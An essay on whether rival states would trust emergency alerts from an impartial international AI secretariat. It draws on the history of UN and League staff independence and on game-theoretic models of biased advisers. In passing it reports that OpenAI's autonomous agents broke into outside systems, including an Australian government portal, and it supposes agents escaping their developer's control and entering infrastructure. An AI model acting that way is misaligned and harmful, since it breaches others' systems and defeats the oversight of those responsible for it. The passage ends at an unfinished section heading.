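# Impartial international secretariats and whether rival states trust their emergency alerts

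## What an international alert body is and why rivals may doubt it

An international alert body is an organisation that states set up together to warn all of them of danger. The best known is the World Health Organization (WHO), whose director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm for outbreaks that may cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes on news of nuclear accidents, and its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, under a system called safeguards. Governments are now discussing something similar for artificial intelligence, after the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had broken into outside computer systems, including an Australian government data portal.

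A warning helps only if governments believe it and act on it. The two governments that matter most in AI, the United States and China, distrust each other, and when a warning hurts one of them, that government has reason to ask whether the other influenced it.

### Who does what

Member states set up the organisation by treaty, pay for it and send delegates to its governing body, an assembly or board that instructs the staff and votes on the budget. WHO has an annual World Health Assembly and a smaller Executive Board; the IAEA has a General Conference and a 35-seat Board of Governors. The member states also choose a head, usually called the director-general or secretary-general. The head and the permanent staff make up the secretariat, which does the daily work and would write and send any alert.

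A secretariat can be independent of each member state individually but not of all of them together, since together they write its mandate and can cut its budget. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who had worked for both the UN and NATO, found little else that international organisations have in common. They all place a multinational staff under a governing body of several states, and they typically forbid staff to take instructions from individual governments and forbid governments to influence staff. Beyond that, some organisations allow what others ban. Tavadian attributes these differences to dependence, because an organisation that needs staff lent by governments (secondment), or money that comes with conditions, may not dare to refuse either. A suspicious government can therefore learn rather little from the word "independent" in a founding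 treaty.

### Independence, impartiality, neutrality and reputation

A secretariat is independent when it takes instructions from no single government, company or donor. The commissions that ran the Rhine and the Danube in the nineteenth century were not independent at first, because their staff came from several countries and took instructions from their own governments. The scholar C. Delisle Burns, whom Tavadian quotes, thought their work no more international than "a crowd at the Gare du Nord".

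Impartiality means applying the same rules and the same standard of evidence to every state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017. In 2024 it used the same standard of proof to attribute a 2015 attack to Islamic State, which was fighting the Syrian government.

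That team named culprits, so it was not neutral in the strict sense of taking no side in a dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the usual example of neutrality, visits prisoners on all sides of a war. It normally raises abuses privately with the captors, because it could lose access if it blamed them publicly.

Perceived impartiality is a state's belief that a body is impartial, whether or not it is. Syria and Russia, for example, rejected the chemical-weapons findings against the Syrian government and disputed the investigating team's legal basis, even though the team's work was even-handed.

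An AI alert body could be independent and impartial but probably not neutral. A warning about an AI model points to the company that built it and the country where that company is based, even if the text names neither. Independence does not guarantee impartiality, because officials who take orders from nobody may still have similar educations or political outlooks and favor one side.

### Four acts inside one alert

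The word "alert" covers several acts, and some invite more suspicion than others. Suppose AI agents from a laboratory in one country break into another country's electricity grid.

The secretariat could relay a report, as the IAEA does under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state that has had an accident notifies the agency, which informs the other states. For the grid, the staff would forward the message from the laboratory's government without adding anything.

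They could also judge whether the report is true, whether the agents are still active, and whether anyone sent them on purpose. That last judgement would matter a great deal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

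Next, the head of the secretariat may declare an emergency by announcing that the event has passed a threshold. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that provides for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), WHO's director-general consults the government concerned and a committee of outside experts but makes the final decision, as with COVID-19 in January 2020. Finally, the secretariat may advise states to take action, such as blocking the AI model's traffic or suspending access to it. WHO's emergency advice does not bind governments, and there is no reason to expect that advice on AI would.

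Relaying a report leaves the least room for suspicion, though staff still choose how fast to pass it on and whether to accept one from a source other than the government concerned. An assessment involves more judgement, but rivals can check it if they can see the evidence. A declaration is the hardest to check because evidence comes in degrees and a declaration is yes or no, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. A PHEIC, for example, must be an "extraordinary" event, among other criteria, and that cannot be measured. Two honest officials could disagree about the same data, and an outside government cannot tell whether the evidence or political pressure decided the outcome.

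Declaring an emergency ranks above giving advice because the declaration settles whether the emergency was real and serious enough. A distrustful government may resent advice most, since its costs fall unevenly. Advice to suspend an American model, for example, takes revenue from an American company and may hand customers to a Chinese one. But that resentment is largely about the judgement already made in the declaration. A designer can also keep the acts separate, making relaying more or less automatic and declarations rare. A body that only relayed information would give rivals little to accuse it of, but it would also tell them little they could not have learned from each other.

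### Where the independent secretariat came from

For most of the nineteenth century, states managed without international secretariats. They met in conferences, and the host supplied the clerks. French officials ran the technical services at the Paris conference of 1865, and a conference's secretary-general usually held a post in the host's government. Between 1826 and 1907 states held more than three hundred conferences and congresses, and these improvised arrangements became less adequate because each new host lacked the experience of the previous host's clerks.

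Permanent offices came out of this inconvenience. At a telegraph conference in Vienna in 1868, the Swiss delegate complained that national administrations were charging different rates for the same traffic, all in good faith, because they were following different conferences and did not know whom to ask. He proposed a standing body to receive and process information and send it out as often as necessary. Such a body is a relay in the sense above, and its purpose was efficiency. Tavadian finds that the founders of these early offices gave no thought to an independent or neutral go-between. The postal, telegraph and patent unions of the period already had a secretariat separate from the governing body. The Danube commission went a little further from 1878, when its member states recognised its staff as international and let the commission appoint them.

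The League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, made staff independence a formal rule. In May 1920 the British statesman Arthur Balfour reported to the League's Council that the League should recruit people with a sense of "international allegiance". The first staff regulations, in 1922, made officials answerable to the Secretary-General alone and barred them from seeking or receiving instructions from any other authority. The rule depended a good deal on who was Secretary-General. On Tavadian's account, the first, Eric Drummond, built up the international character of the staff, and it eroded under his successor, Joseph Avenol.

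The League's regulations bound officials. In the UN Charter of 1945, governments also bound themselves for the first time. The first paragraph of Article 100 bars the Secretary-General and the staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or other outside authority. In the second, every member state undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of these officials' responsibilities and not to try to influence them in their work. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff according to rules set by the General Assembly. Efficiency, competence and integrity come first, but the Secretary-General must also pay due regard to recruiting from as wide a geographical range as possible. Neither article sets a penalty for a breach.

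### The Soviet proposal for three heads

In 1960 the Soviet Union, one of the main signatories of the UN Charter, attacked the idea of an impartial secretariat. The Security Council had sent a UN force to the Congo, which was newly independent and falling apart, and left much of the direction to the Secretary-General, the Swede Dag Hammarskjöld. The Soviet government accused him of working for the West against the Congolese prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. On 23 September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed to the General Assembly that it replace the post with a three-person executive, with one member each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. In February 1961, after news of Lumumba's killing, the Soviet government announced that it no longer recognised Hammarskjöld as Secretary-General.

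Khrushchev wanted three heads, one from each camp, because, as he told the American columnist Walter Lippmann, there were neutral countries but no neutral men. If every official favours one camp, it is more honest to represent the camps openly and require them to agree. This argument is better than its reputation, because an alert signed by all three heads would have been very hard for any bloc to dismiss. But any one head could have stopped an alert by refusing to sign, and the head most likely to refuse would have been the one whose own side had caused the emergency.

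Hammarskjöld answered in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He argued that if no official can be impartial, an international staff can only be made up of national representatives, which would return states to where they stood before the League. He admitted that impartiality had become harder since the League, whose secretariat was mostly administrative. The Charter gave the Secretary-General political duties, and the Council handed him resolutions so loosely worded that carrying them out meant choosing between parties, while doing nothing also favoured somebody.

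His defence separated an official's feelings from the official's actions. An international civil servant may have sympathies, as a judge may, but must make sure they do not affect the work. The Charter's principles, the law and consultation with delegations all limit personal choice. The choices that remain depend on the official's integrity, and he argued that if integrity leads to conflict with some interest, the conflict is a sign of neutrality rather than a failure of it.

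This is a good answer to the claim that impartial officials cannot exist, but it is less useful to a government trying to judge whether a particular official is impartial. An official who favoured the other side would also meet with protest and could also call it proof of integrity. Hammarskjöld's argument ultimately relies on the official's conscience, which outsiders cannot inspect. The Soviet proposal found little support, even among the newly independent states the Soviet Union had courted. After Hammarskjöld died in an air crash in September 1961, the member states appointed another single Secretary-General, U Thant of Burma.

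### What exists for AI in December 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's mandate includes no emergency function.

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission signed it, but the United States and China did not. The call asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Deciding that a model had crossed a threshold would come close to declaring an emergency, and the call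 does not specify who would decide. Singapore's proposed pilot for reporting AI incidents, the call issued in Paris in November and the appeal that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made in Barbados are also requests to governments, and none of them creates an office with the power to warn. The American position is a serious obstacle to all these efforts. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

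Washington has preferred to deal with Beijing directly. The Chinese state agency Xinhua (2026) reported in *Urgent* that when Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House described the channel as one for "SI incidents", using the abbreviation for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first round of the dialogue had already taken place that month as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. This arrangement is convenient but may leave the channel exposed to disputes over tariffs and chips.

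On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington, gave a little more detail, speaking of rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported his view that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. It added that no public statement settled who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented for The Straits Times, asked whether the text defined an "incident" at all, and whether the word meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

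The leaders met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, and added little on this point. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the United States had yet to publish an account. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" an incident notification channel, whose scope and operation were still unclear. That is weaker than September's "establish", but the wording is the newspaper's and may not reflect a retreat. The Taiwanese outlet UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話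 登場*, reported that the next round of the dialogue was fixed for 27 November.

Even a working channel between two governments would differ fundamentally from an alert body because it would have no secretariat. Each government would speak for itself, and other states would hear nothing unless one of the two told them. A government that reports trouble with its own model is admitting something against its interest, which makes the report easier to believe, but its silence would be harder to interpret.

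No treaty or UN resolution appears to authorize any international body to declare an AI emergency or issue AI alerts to all states. The nearest equivalent is in the European Union, where the AI Act lets a panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the EU's AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level. WHO could declare a PHEIC if a pathogen designed with AI spread, but the declaration would concern the disease, not the model. The remaining option is Article 99 of the UN Charter, which since 1945 has allowed the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that, in the Secretary-General's opinion, may threaten international peace and security. An AI emergency could qualify, but the United States and China can each veto any action proposed in the fifteen-member Council.

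## Working out when a state should believe and act on an alert

If an AI alert body existed and announced that AI agents had escaped their developer's control, the government of the developer's country would have to decide whether to make the company suspend the model. The government would not have chosen the officials who wrote the alert, and it might not see all their evidence. It could still work out a sensible response from what it believed before the alert, how reliable it thought the body was, and the drawbacks of acting.

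### How far an alert should move belief

Say the government's own regulators have noticed odd network traffic and put the chance of a real emergency at 5%. This starting probability is called the prior. The government also needs to estimate the body's detection rate, which is the chance that it issues an alert when there is an emergency, and its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it issues one when there is no emergency.

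Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the three numbers. In words, the probability of an emergency after an alert is the share of all possible alerts, true and false, that would be true. As a formula:

P(emergency | alert) = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

A neutral body might detect 90% of emergencies and raise false alarms in 5% of other situations. If 500 of 10,000 situations were emergencies, it would send 450 true alerts, plus 475 false ones from the remaining 9,500 situations. The body would judge most situations correctly, but only about 49% of its alerts would be true because emergencies are rare.

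Now suppose the government thinks that the body is hostile and that it issues alerts on weak evidence. The detection rate stays at 90%, but the false alarm rate rises to 30%. The body would send 2,850 false alarms along with the 450 true ones, so an alert would raise the government's belief that the emergency is real to only about 14%.

A body that favours this government would avoid embarrassing it unless the evidence were overwhelming, so it might detect only 50% of emergencies and raise false alarms 1% of the time. If it does issue an alert, the government's belief that there is an emergency rises to about 72%. Its silence is less reassuring, though, because the chance of an emergency is still 2.6% after silence from the friendly body, against 0.6% after silence from the neutral one.

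The ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate determines how persuasive an alert is. It is 18 for the neutral body, 3 for the hostile one and 50 for the friendly one. Even if a body catches nearly every emergency, a government learns little from its alert if the body would have sent the same alert without an emergency.

### How sure a state must be before it acts

A government does not need to be certain, or even to think an emergency likely, before it acts. It should act when the probability of an emergency, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. Rearranged, this gives the action threshold:

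action threshold = cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

If suspending the model costs the country $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the alert is true, the government should suspend it when the probability that the alert is true is above 20%.

| Body, as the government sees it | Detection | False alarms | Belief after an alert | Belief after silence | Acts on an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
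| Neutral | 90% | 5% | 49% | 0.6% | Yes |
| Hostile to the government | 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% | No |
| Friendly to the government | 50% | 1% | 72% | 2.6% | Yes |

The body with the most believable alerts is not necessarily the most useful. Without any alert body, this government would not suspend the model, and its expected loss would be $500 million (5% of $10 billion). Following the neutral body's alerts reduces the expected loss to about $235 million, counting both needless suspensions and missed emergencies. With the friendly body, the expected loss is about $319 million, because that body misses half the emergencies. Following the hostile body's alerts would raise it to about $710 million, so the government is right to ignore them.

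When acting is expensive enough to push the threshold above roughly 34%, the friendly body becomes more useful than the neutral one, because avoiding needless suspensions then matters more than catching every emergency. Above 49%, only the friendly body's alert could persuade the government to act. The threshold could easily be that high. If suspending the model prevented only $3 billion of the damage, because copies of the agents were already running elsewhere, it would be 67%.

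Other governments can do the same calculation with their own losses. A foreign government might lose very little by blocking the model's traffic, so its threshold might be 2%. With a prior of 5%, it would block the traffic without any alert. Silence from a neutral body would lower its estimate to 0.6%, and it could lift the block. Silence from a body that favours the developer's country would lower the estimate only to 2.6%, so the block would stay.

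All these rates are the government's own estimates, and it may be unsure whether the body is neutral or hostile. If it thinks the two equally likely, an alert raises its belief that the emergency is real to about 21%, just enough to justify acting. If it puts the chance of hostility above about 56%, it should ignore the alert. Because a hostile body sends alerts much more often, a government that began evenly divided should put the chance of hostility at 78% after an alert. It would therefore act on the alert while trusting the body less than before, even if the body were perfectly honest. Later confirmation of the alert could reverse that loss of trust, but many alerts will never be confirmed.

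### Why an adviser with its own aims cannot be precise

So far the false-alarm rate has been a given number. Economists and political scientists have tried to explain where it comes from by asking what an adviser with its own interests would choose to report. Most of this work starts from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, represented as a single quantity such as the severity of a threat. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Such messages are called "cheap talk" because sending one, true or false, carries no penalty in itself.

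Crawford and Sobel found that the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) identified incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

An example shows why the message has to be vague. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the secretariat always wants a response 10 points stronger than the government does. If the secretariat reported exact numbers and the government believed them, it would add 10 to each. The government would foresee this and subtract 10, so the secretariat would add more, and exact reporting would break down. Two broad messages can still work. "Low" means a severity below 30, and the government responds at the average of that range, 15. "High" means a severity above 30, and the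 government responds at 65. At a severity of exactly 30, the secretariat would like a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to misreport in either direction.

If the gap between the two sides were under about 8 points, three levels of warning could be credible. If it were 25 points or more, no message would be. This illustrates Crawford and Sobel's result that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike. The government in the example is never fooled, because it knows exactly how the secretariat leans, but it gets less detailed information. A secretariat that wants much stronger precautions than its members should therefore not expect them to take a finely graded warning scale at face value.

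### When a biased source is worth hearing

If similar preferences help, a government may prefer an adviser that shares its leanings to a neutral one. *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), by the political scientist Calvert, assumes only that a decision maker wants the best outcome and that advice is imperfect. It shows that, in some reasonable circumstances, such a person should seek out advisers who share their leanings, even when those advisers are no cheaper or more pleasant to consult. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. When a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, the surprise alerts a leader to a danger. The friendly body's 72% alert works the same way.

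*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) turns Calvert's problem into a game in which the adviser chooses what to report. A policy maker decides whether to go ahead with a project whose effects only the adviser knows. The adviser can call the project good or bad, and everyone knows how far each of them leans towards it. In this case, the project could be letting the AI model keep running, with unknown effects anywhere between −100 and +100. A government that leans 40 points towards keeping it running would do so if it heard nothing.

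An adviser that leans 50 points against the model warns whenever the model's effects fall below +50. That includes so many harmless cases that the average effect after a warning is only −25, which leaves the government 15 points in favour, so it carries on. An adviser with no leaning warns when the effects are below zero. The average effect after a warning is then −50, and the government stops. The government does best with an adviser that shares its leaning, because that adviser warns only when the government itself would want to stop. The government's expected gain is 40 with no advice, 45 with the neutral adviser and 49 with the adviser that shares its leaning. With an adviser that leans 90 points towards the model, the gain is only about 43, because that adviser almost never warns.

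The neutral adviser thus provides a little over half of the possible benefit, and can do so for governments with quite different leanings. No international body can share the leanings of both the United States and China. Letterie and Swank also consider a parliament that must approve the project and is more sceptical than the policy maker. If the parliament is sceptical enough, the policy maker gives up some information by picking an adviser closer to the parliament's view, whose endorsement will persuade more people. A government that must convince its own legislature or its allies about an AI emergency would have a similar reason to prefer a body that does not simply agree with it.

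The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied the argument to disputes between states, and his conclusion is more troubling for a neutral secretariat. In the model in *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), one state holds something that a rival may be willing to fight for, but the holder does not know the rival's cost of fighting. It can make a concession to avoid war, and it concedes more when it thinks the rival is more likely to fight. A mediator has imperfect information about the rival and can pass it on. In Kydd's numerical example, the information is wrong 40% of the time, so an honest message that the holder believes moves its estimate that the rival will not fight from 50% to 60% or 40%, depending on the message.

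Kydd assumes that war harms the mediator. An unbiased mediator has no other stake in the dispute, so it will always tell the state holding the disputed good that its rival is ready to fight, because this brings a concession and lowers the risk of war. The holder knows this and learns nothing from the warning. A mediator that sympathises with the holder also wants it to keep what it has, so it is willing to say when the rival is bluffing, which makes its warnings believable. The sympathy can't be too strong, though, because an extreme partisan would encourage the holder to take risks that the holder itself would reject.

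Kydd uses two cases to illustrate this. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, to accept a settlement over Kosovo. Russia favoured Serbia, so its warning about a NATO ground invasion carried weight. But NATO had also bombed Serbia for nearly three months by then, which weakens the case as evidence that a friendly messenger is more persuasive.

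An alert body that cared only about preventing emergencies, and bore none of the burden of precautions, would be like Kydd's unbiased mediator. It would never want to give an all-clear, so governments would learn nothing from its alarms. Impartiality between states would not solve this, because the body would still favour caution.

Kydd allows for two exceptions. First, an unbiased expert may be credible when the uncertainty concerns facts that nobody yet knows, rather than one side's hidden intentions. Whether escaped agents are still active is mostly a question of fact, but his argument still applies fully to whether a government sent them on purpose. Second, reputation may also keep an adviser honest if others can check its statements later. Kydd points out that this is hard when the warning works, because if the holder makes a concession and there is no war, nobody finds out whether the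 rival would have fought. Similarly, if a government suspends a model and nothing happens, it may never learn whether the alert was right.

Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, later reached a different answer for a different task, persuading two parties to trust each other. A mediator biased towards one side fails, and so does one that cares only about cooperation. To succeed in a single round, a mediator must care about the issue, hold a moderate position and not find conflict too costly. This task is closer to that of a standing alert body, which both rivals must believe about both rivals' laboratories. If the body favoured the United States, its warnings would be persuasive about an American model but not about a Chinese one.

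One possible remedy is to hear from partisans on both sides. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) compares consulting one perfectly informed expert with consulting two. The second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction. If they are biased in opposite directions, the second expert helps unless both are extremists. With the rates from the example above, and if the two bodies judge independently, alerts from both the hostile and the friendly body would raise belief to about 89%. This gives some support to Khrushchev's idea of openly partisan officials, provided each could issue a warning alone and none could block another's.

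### Why a government's own experts matter

In *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, the political scientists Songying Fang and Randall Stone modelled a problem close to that of an alert body. They asked how WHO could make a government believe a warning when everyone expects WHO to favour extreme precautions. They had in mind cases such as the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in southern China. In the model, changing policy burdens the government's leader but not the organisation. The leader can either set policy directly or hand the decision to a domestic expert who knows local conditions better.

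If the domestic experts are unbiased, the organisation always wants them in charge. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate the danger so that the leader hands them the decision, and the leader, knowing this, cannot rely on its warning. If the experts are probably alarmists, the organisation may want them in charge only when it believes the danger is real, and its warning is then credible. If the experts are likely to resist any change, the leader again cannot rely on the warning.

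A government that thinks its own AI safety officials are too anxious may thus have good reason to listen to them when a more moderate secretariat agrees. Fang and Stone illustrate their argument with China's climate policy, in which experts gained influence after the UN climate panel's 2007 report. This single case is suggestive but does not test the argument, and the result depends on the leader having to choose between deciding alone and handing over control. Unlike most theories of this kind, theirs applies to authoritarian governments as well as elected ones.

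### What approval tells foreign publics

Alerts have audiences besides governments. The UN Security Council is a parallel case, because states often seek its approval before using force even when they don't need military help. In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), Thompson argues that they do so because approval conveys information. He assumes that leaders already understand the consequences of security policy without the Council's help, but don't know how far the intervening state's ambitions go. By accepting delay, scrutiny and limits on its freedom of action, that state shows that its aims are modest, since a more aggressive state would be unwilling to accept these constraints.

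Ordinary citizens know much less and look for shortcuts. Thompson argues that they can rely on a body whose members are diverse and broadly representative of the world, because such a body would not approve a purely selfish policy. Approval from a coalition of friendly states is less informative, since its members would probably have agreed anyway. In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. The poll measured only stated trust, and Thompson's main evidence is a single case, the 1990–91 Gulf War, in which the United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions, the last authorising force.

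The political scientist Terrence Chapman tried to show which institutions persuade the public most. In the model in his 2007 paper, *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy*, a leader and an institution both know what a proposed policy would do, but the public does not. Chapman concluded that support from an institution that prefers the status quo is the most convincing, because such an institution would normally object. Fey, Jo and Kenkel (2012), in *Information and International Institutions Revisited*, found that his solution was wrong because the public did not update its beliefs correctly and some players could have done better by behaving differently. When they solved the model again, they found outcomes in which the institution's leanings had no effect on public support.

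The intuition may still be right, and some evidence for it does not depend on the faulty solution. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman 2009) examines changes in American presidents' approval ratings around military disputes between 1946 and 2001. Approval rose more after a supportive resolution when the Council's veto-holding members were further from the United States in their foreign policy preferences. But the Council may have backed the United States despite those differences only when its case was unusually good, and the public may have responded to the case itself. The finding is also about Americans judging their own president, so it is only indirect evidence about how Chinese or American citizens would react to a warning about their own country's AI.

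### The objection that states trust only themselves

Realists, who explain international relations by power and national interest, would doubt most of this. In one version of their view, which Kydd describes, a mediator that only provides information should make no difference, whether it is biased or impartial. In another, outside parties matter only when they are powerful enough to bribe or threaten. On this view, governments consult their own intelligence services and then do what suits them. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 while UN inspectors were still asking for more time.

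One part of the objection, about intelligence, concerns what the government believes before the alert. If it acts once it thinks an emergency is at least 20% likely, the neutral body's alert changes its decision only if its initial estimate is between about 1.4% and 20%. Below that range the alert is not enough, and above it the government would act anyway. A state with excellent intelligence about a laboratory will often start outside the range. It may also have supplied the secretariat with the evidence, in which case it learns nothing new from the alert.

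Most governments do not have such intelligence about advanced AI laboratories. Even a well-informed government has to choose between its own analysts, who share its aims but may lack the facts, and outsiders, who may have the facts but have their own aims. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) studied this choice in *The Choice of Political Advisors* and found that when the better-informed adviser becomes somewhat more biased, a leader may drop the loyal adviser to keep the better-informed one truthful. The leader returns to the loyal adviser only when the bias grows further.

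The part about interests is harder to answer because it concerns the threshold, which evidence cannot lower. Suppose suspending the model costs its home country $2 billion, while the emergency would do $1 billion of damage there and most of its damage abroad. The threshold is then 200%. Even if the government is certain that the alert is true, it has no self-interested reason to act, although its country is best placed to stop the emergency.

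The alert could still influence the government by convincing others. Foreign governments that believe it can block the model, demand compensation or threaten sanctions, and the home country's citizens may punish a government that ignores it. Each of these responses raises the loss that the government would avoid by acting. If they added $9 billion, the threshold would fall back to 20%. The government would still be following its interests, as the realist claims, but an alert can change those interests.

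## Choosing the head and staff

A government that receives an alert can rarely watch the officials who wrote it, so it will guess whether the body is neutral or hostile from who leads them, which countries and employers they came from, and who could fire them. The founding states can set rules for all of this in advance, but most of these rules have drawbacks. A rule that shields officials from one government may also make them less expert, or harder to remove when they do their jobs badly.

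### Who appoints the head

The Security Council recommends one candidate for UN Secretary-General, and the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General. The candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France). At WHO, the Executive Board nominates up to three candidates for Director-General, and all member states choose among them by secret ballot.

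If the United States and China can both veto the appointment, neither can easily dismiss the head's later warnings by claiming that the other installed a partisan. But the veto also rules out anyone who has seriously annoyed either government, and the job requires someone willing to do so.

Vetoes also produce deadlock. On 30 November 2026 the Council held its tenth informal vote on a successor to António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December. Every candidate met opposition from at least one permanent member, and ten rounds equalled the record from 1996, according to the news site Infokava. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the UN has not said what would happen on 1 January, and that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might have to make contingency plans.

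A vote of all members would avoid the deadlock, but it could install a head whom Washington or Beijing had voted against. Under either system, an alert body needs a deputy who takes over automatically with full power to issue alerts.

### How long the head serves

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*, the UN Charter has no rule on the Secretary-General's tenure. By convention, most holders have served two five-year terms. WHO's director-general may serve two terms of five years. The IAEA appoints its head for four years at a time with no limit on renewals, and the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix led it for sixteen years.

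Renewable terms let members keep a good head and quietly drop a bad one. They also give a head near the end of a first term a reason to delay an alert about a state whose vote will matter. On 30 November, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian candidate for Secretary-General, offered to serve a single five-year term, which she said would allow hard choices "without one eye on a second mandate" (Arab News, *UN chief contender proposes single term to break deadlock*). She finished last in that day's vote.

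A single term may suit an alert body better than the UN, because withholding one alert at the wrong moment can do more harm than losing a year of UN reform. But five years is short for a head who must first learn the job, and members lose the milder sanction of refusing a second term, which leaves them only dismissal. The European Central Bank deals with the first problem by giving its president a single eight-year term.

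### Career posts, fixed terms and loans

Officials in career posts, which last until retirement, have the least reason to please anybody. Such posts suit work in which knowledge stays useful, but an AI specialist hired in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2030, with thirty years left before retirement.

Fixed terms bring in new people, and the IAEA normally limits its professional staff to seven years. But someone must decide on each extension, and a government can pressure that person. Secondment from a government or company can bring scarce expertise at little cost to the budget, but the official's next promotion depends on the employer that lent them. The Soviet Union filled most of its UN posts with seconded officials, who expected to return to government service.

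In the early 1950s the United States put pressure on staff who were not on loan. A federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about communist ties. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed a number of them. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN or had applied for jobs there. Lie let FBI agents work inside UN headquarters.

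Twenty-one of the dismissed employees appealed to the UN's administrative tribunal, which found for eleven of them in 1953. The United States opposed paying them compensation, but in 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had no right to refuse it. Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, ended the FBI's presence in the building. He did not take back the staff whom the tribunal wanted reinstated, and paid them compensation instead.

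The American director-general of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, declined to renew the contracts of several Americans who would not cooperate with the loyalty board. One of them, Leff, took the case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, and won in 1955. In the passage that Tavadian quotes, the judges reasoned that if UNESCO helped one government investigate a citizen's loyalty, it would have to do the same for any of its seventy-two member states, and every official would be insecure. This argument did not depend on whether the accusations were true, so it would have applied equally to a Soviet demand.

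Truman's order formally left the decision to the head of each organisation, with the American government only giving advice, but this did little to protect the staff. Tavadian recommends that organisations ban dismissals demanded by a member state. He also argues that officials owe their duties to the organisation and never directly to a government, so that the organisation acts as an intermediary.

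An AI alert body would face the same problem, because governments would have real security reasons to vet anyone who handled the details of a dangerous model. The body could accept information about a candidate from any government if it checked the information itself and let the candidate reply. But intelligence services seldom share much on those terms, and a government might withhold secrets from staff it had not cleared.

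Most pressure is less dramatic than this. In Brookings' *The case for international civil servants*, a former head of the UN Development Programme recalled that governments constantly made "requests", some of which, often from superpowers, clearly violated Article 100 of the Charter. Avoiding them took a lot of time, but in the former head's experience staff could and did follow the article.

### Merit and national shares

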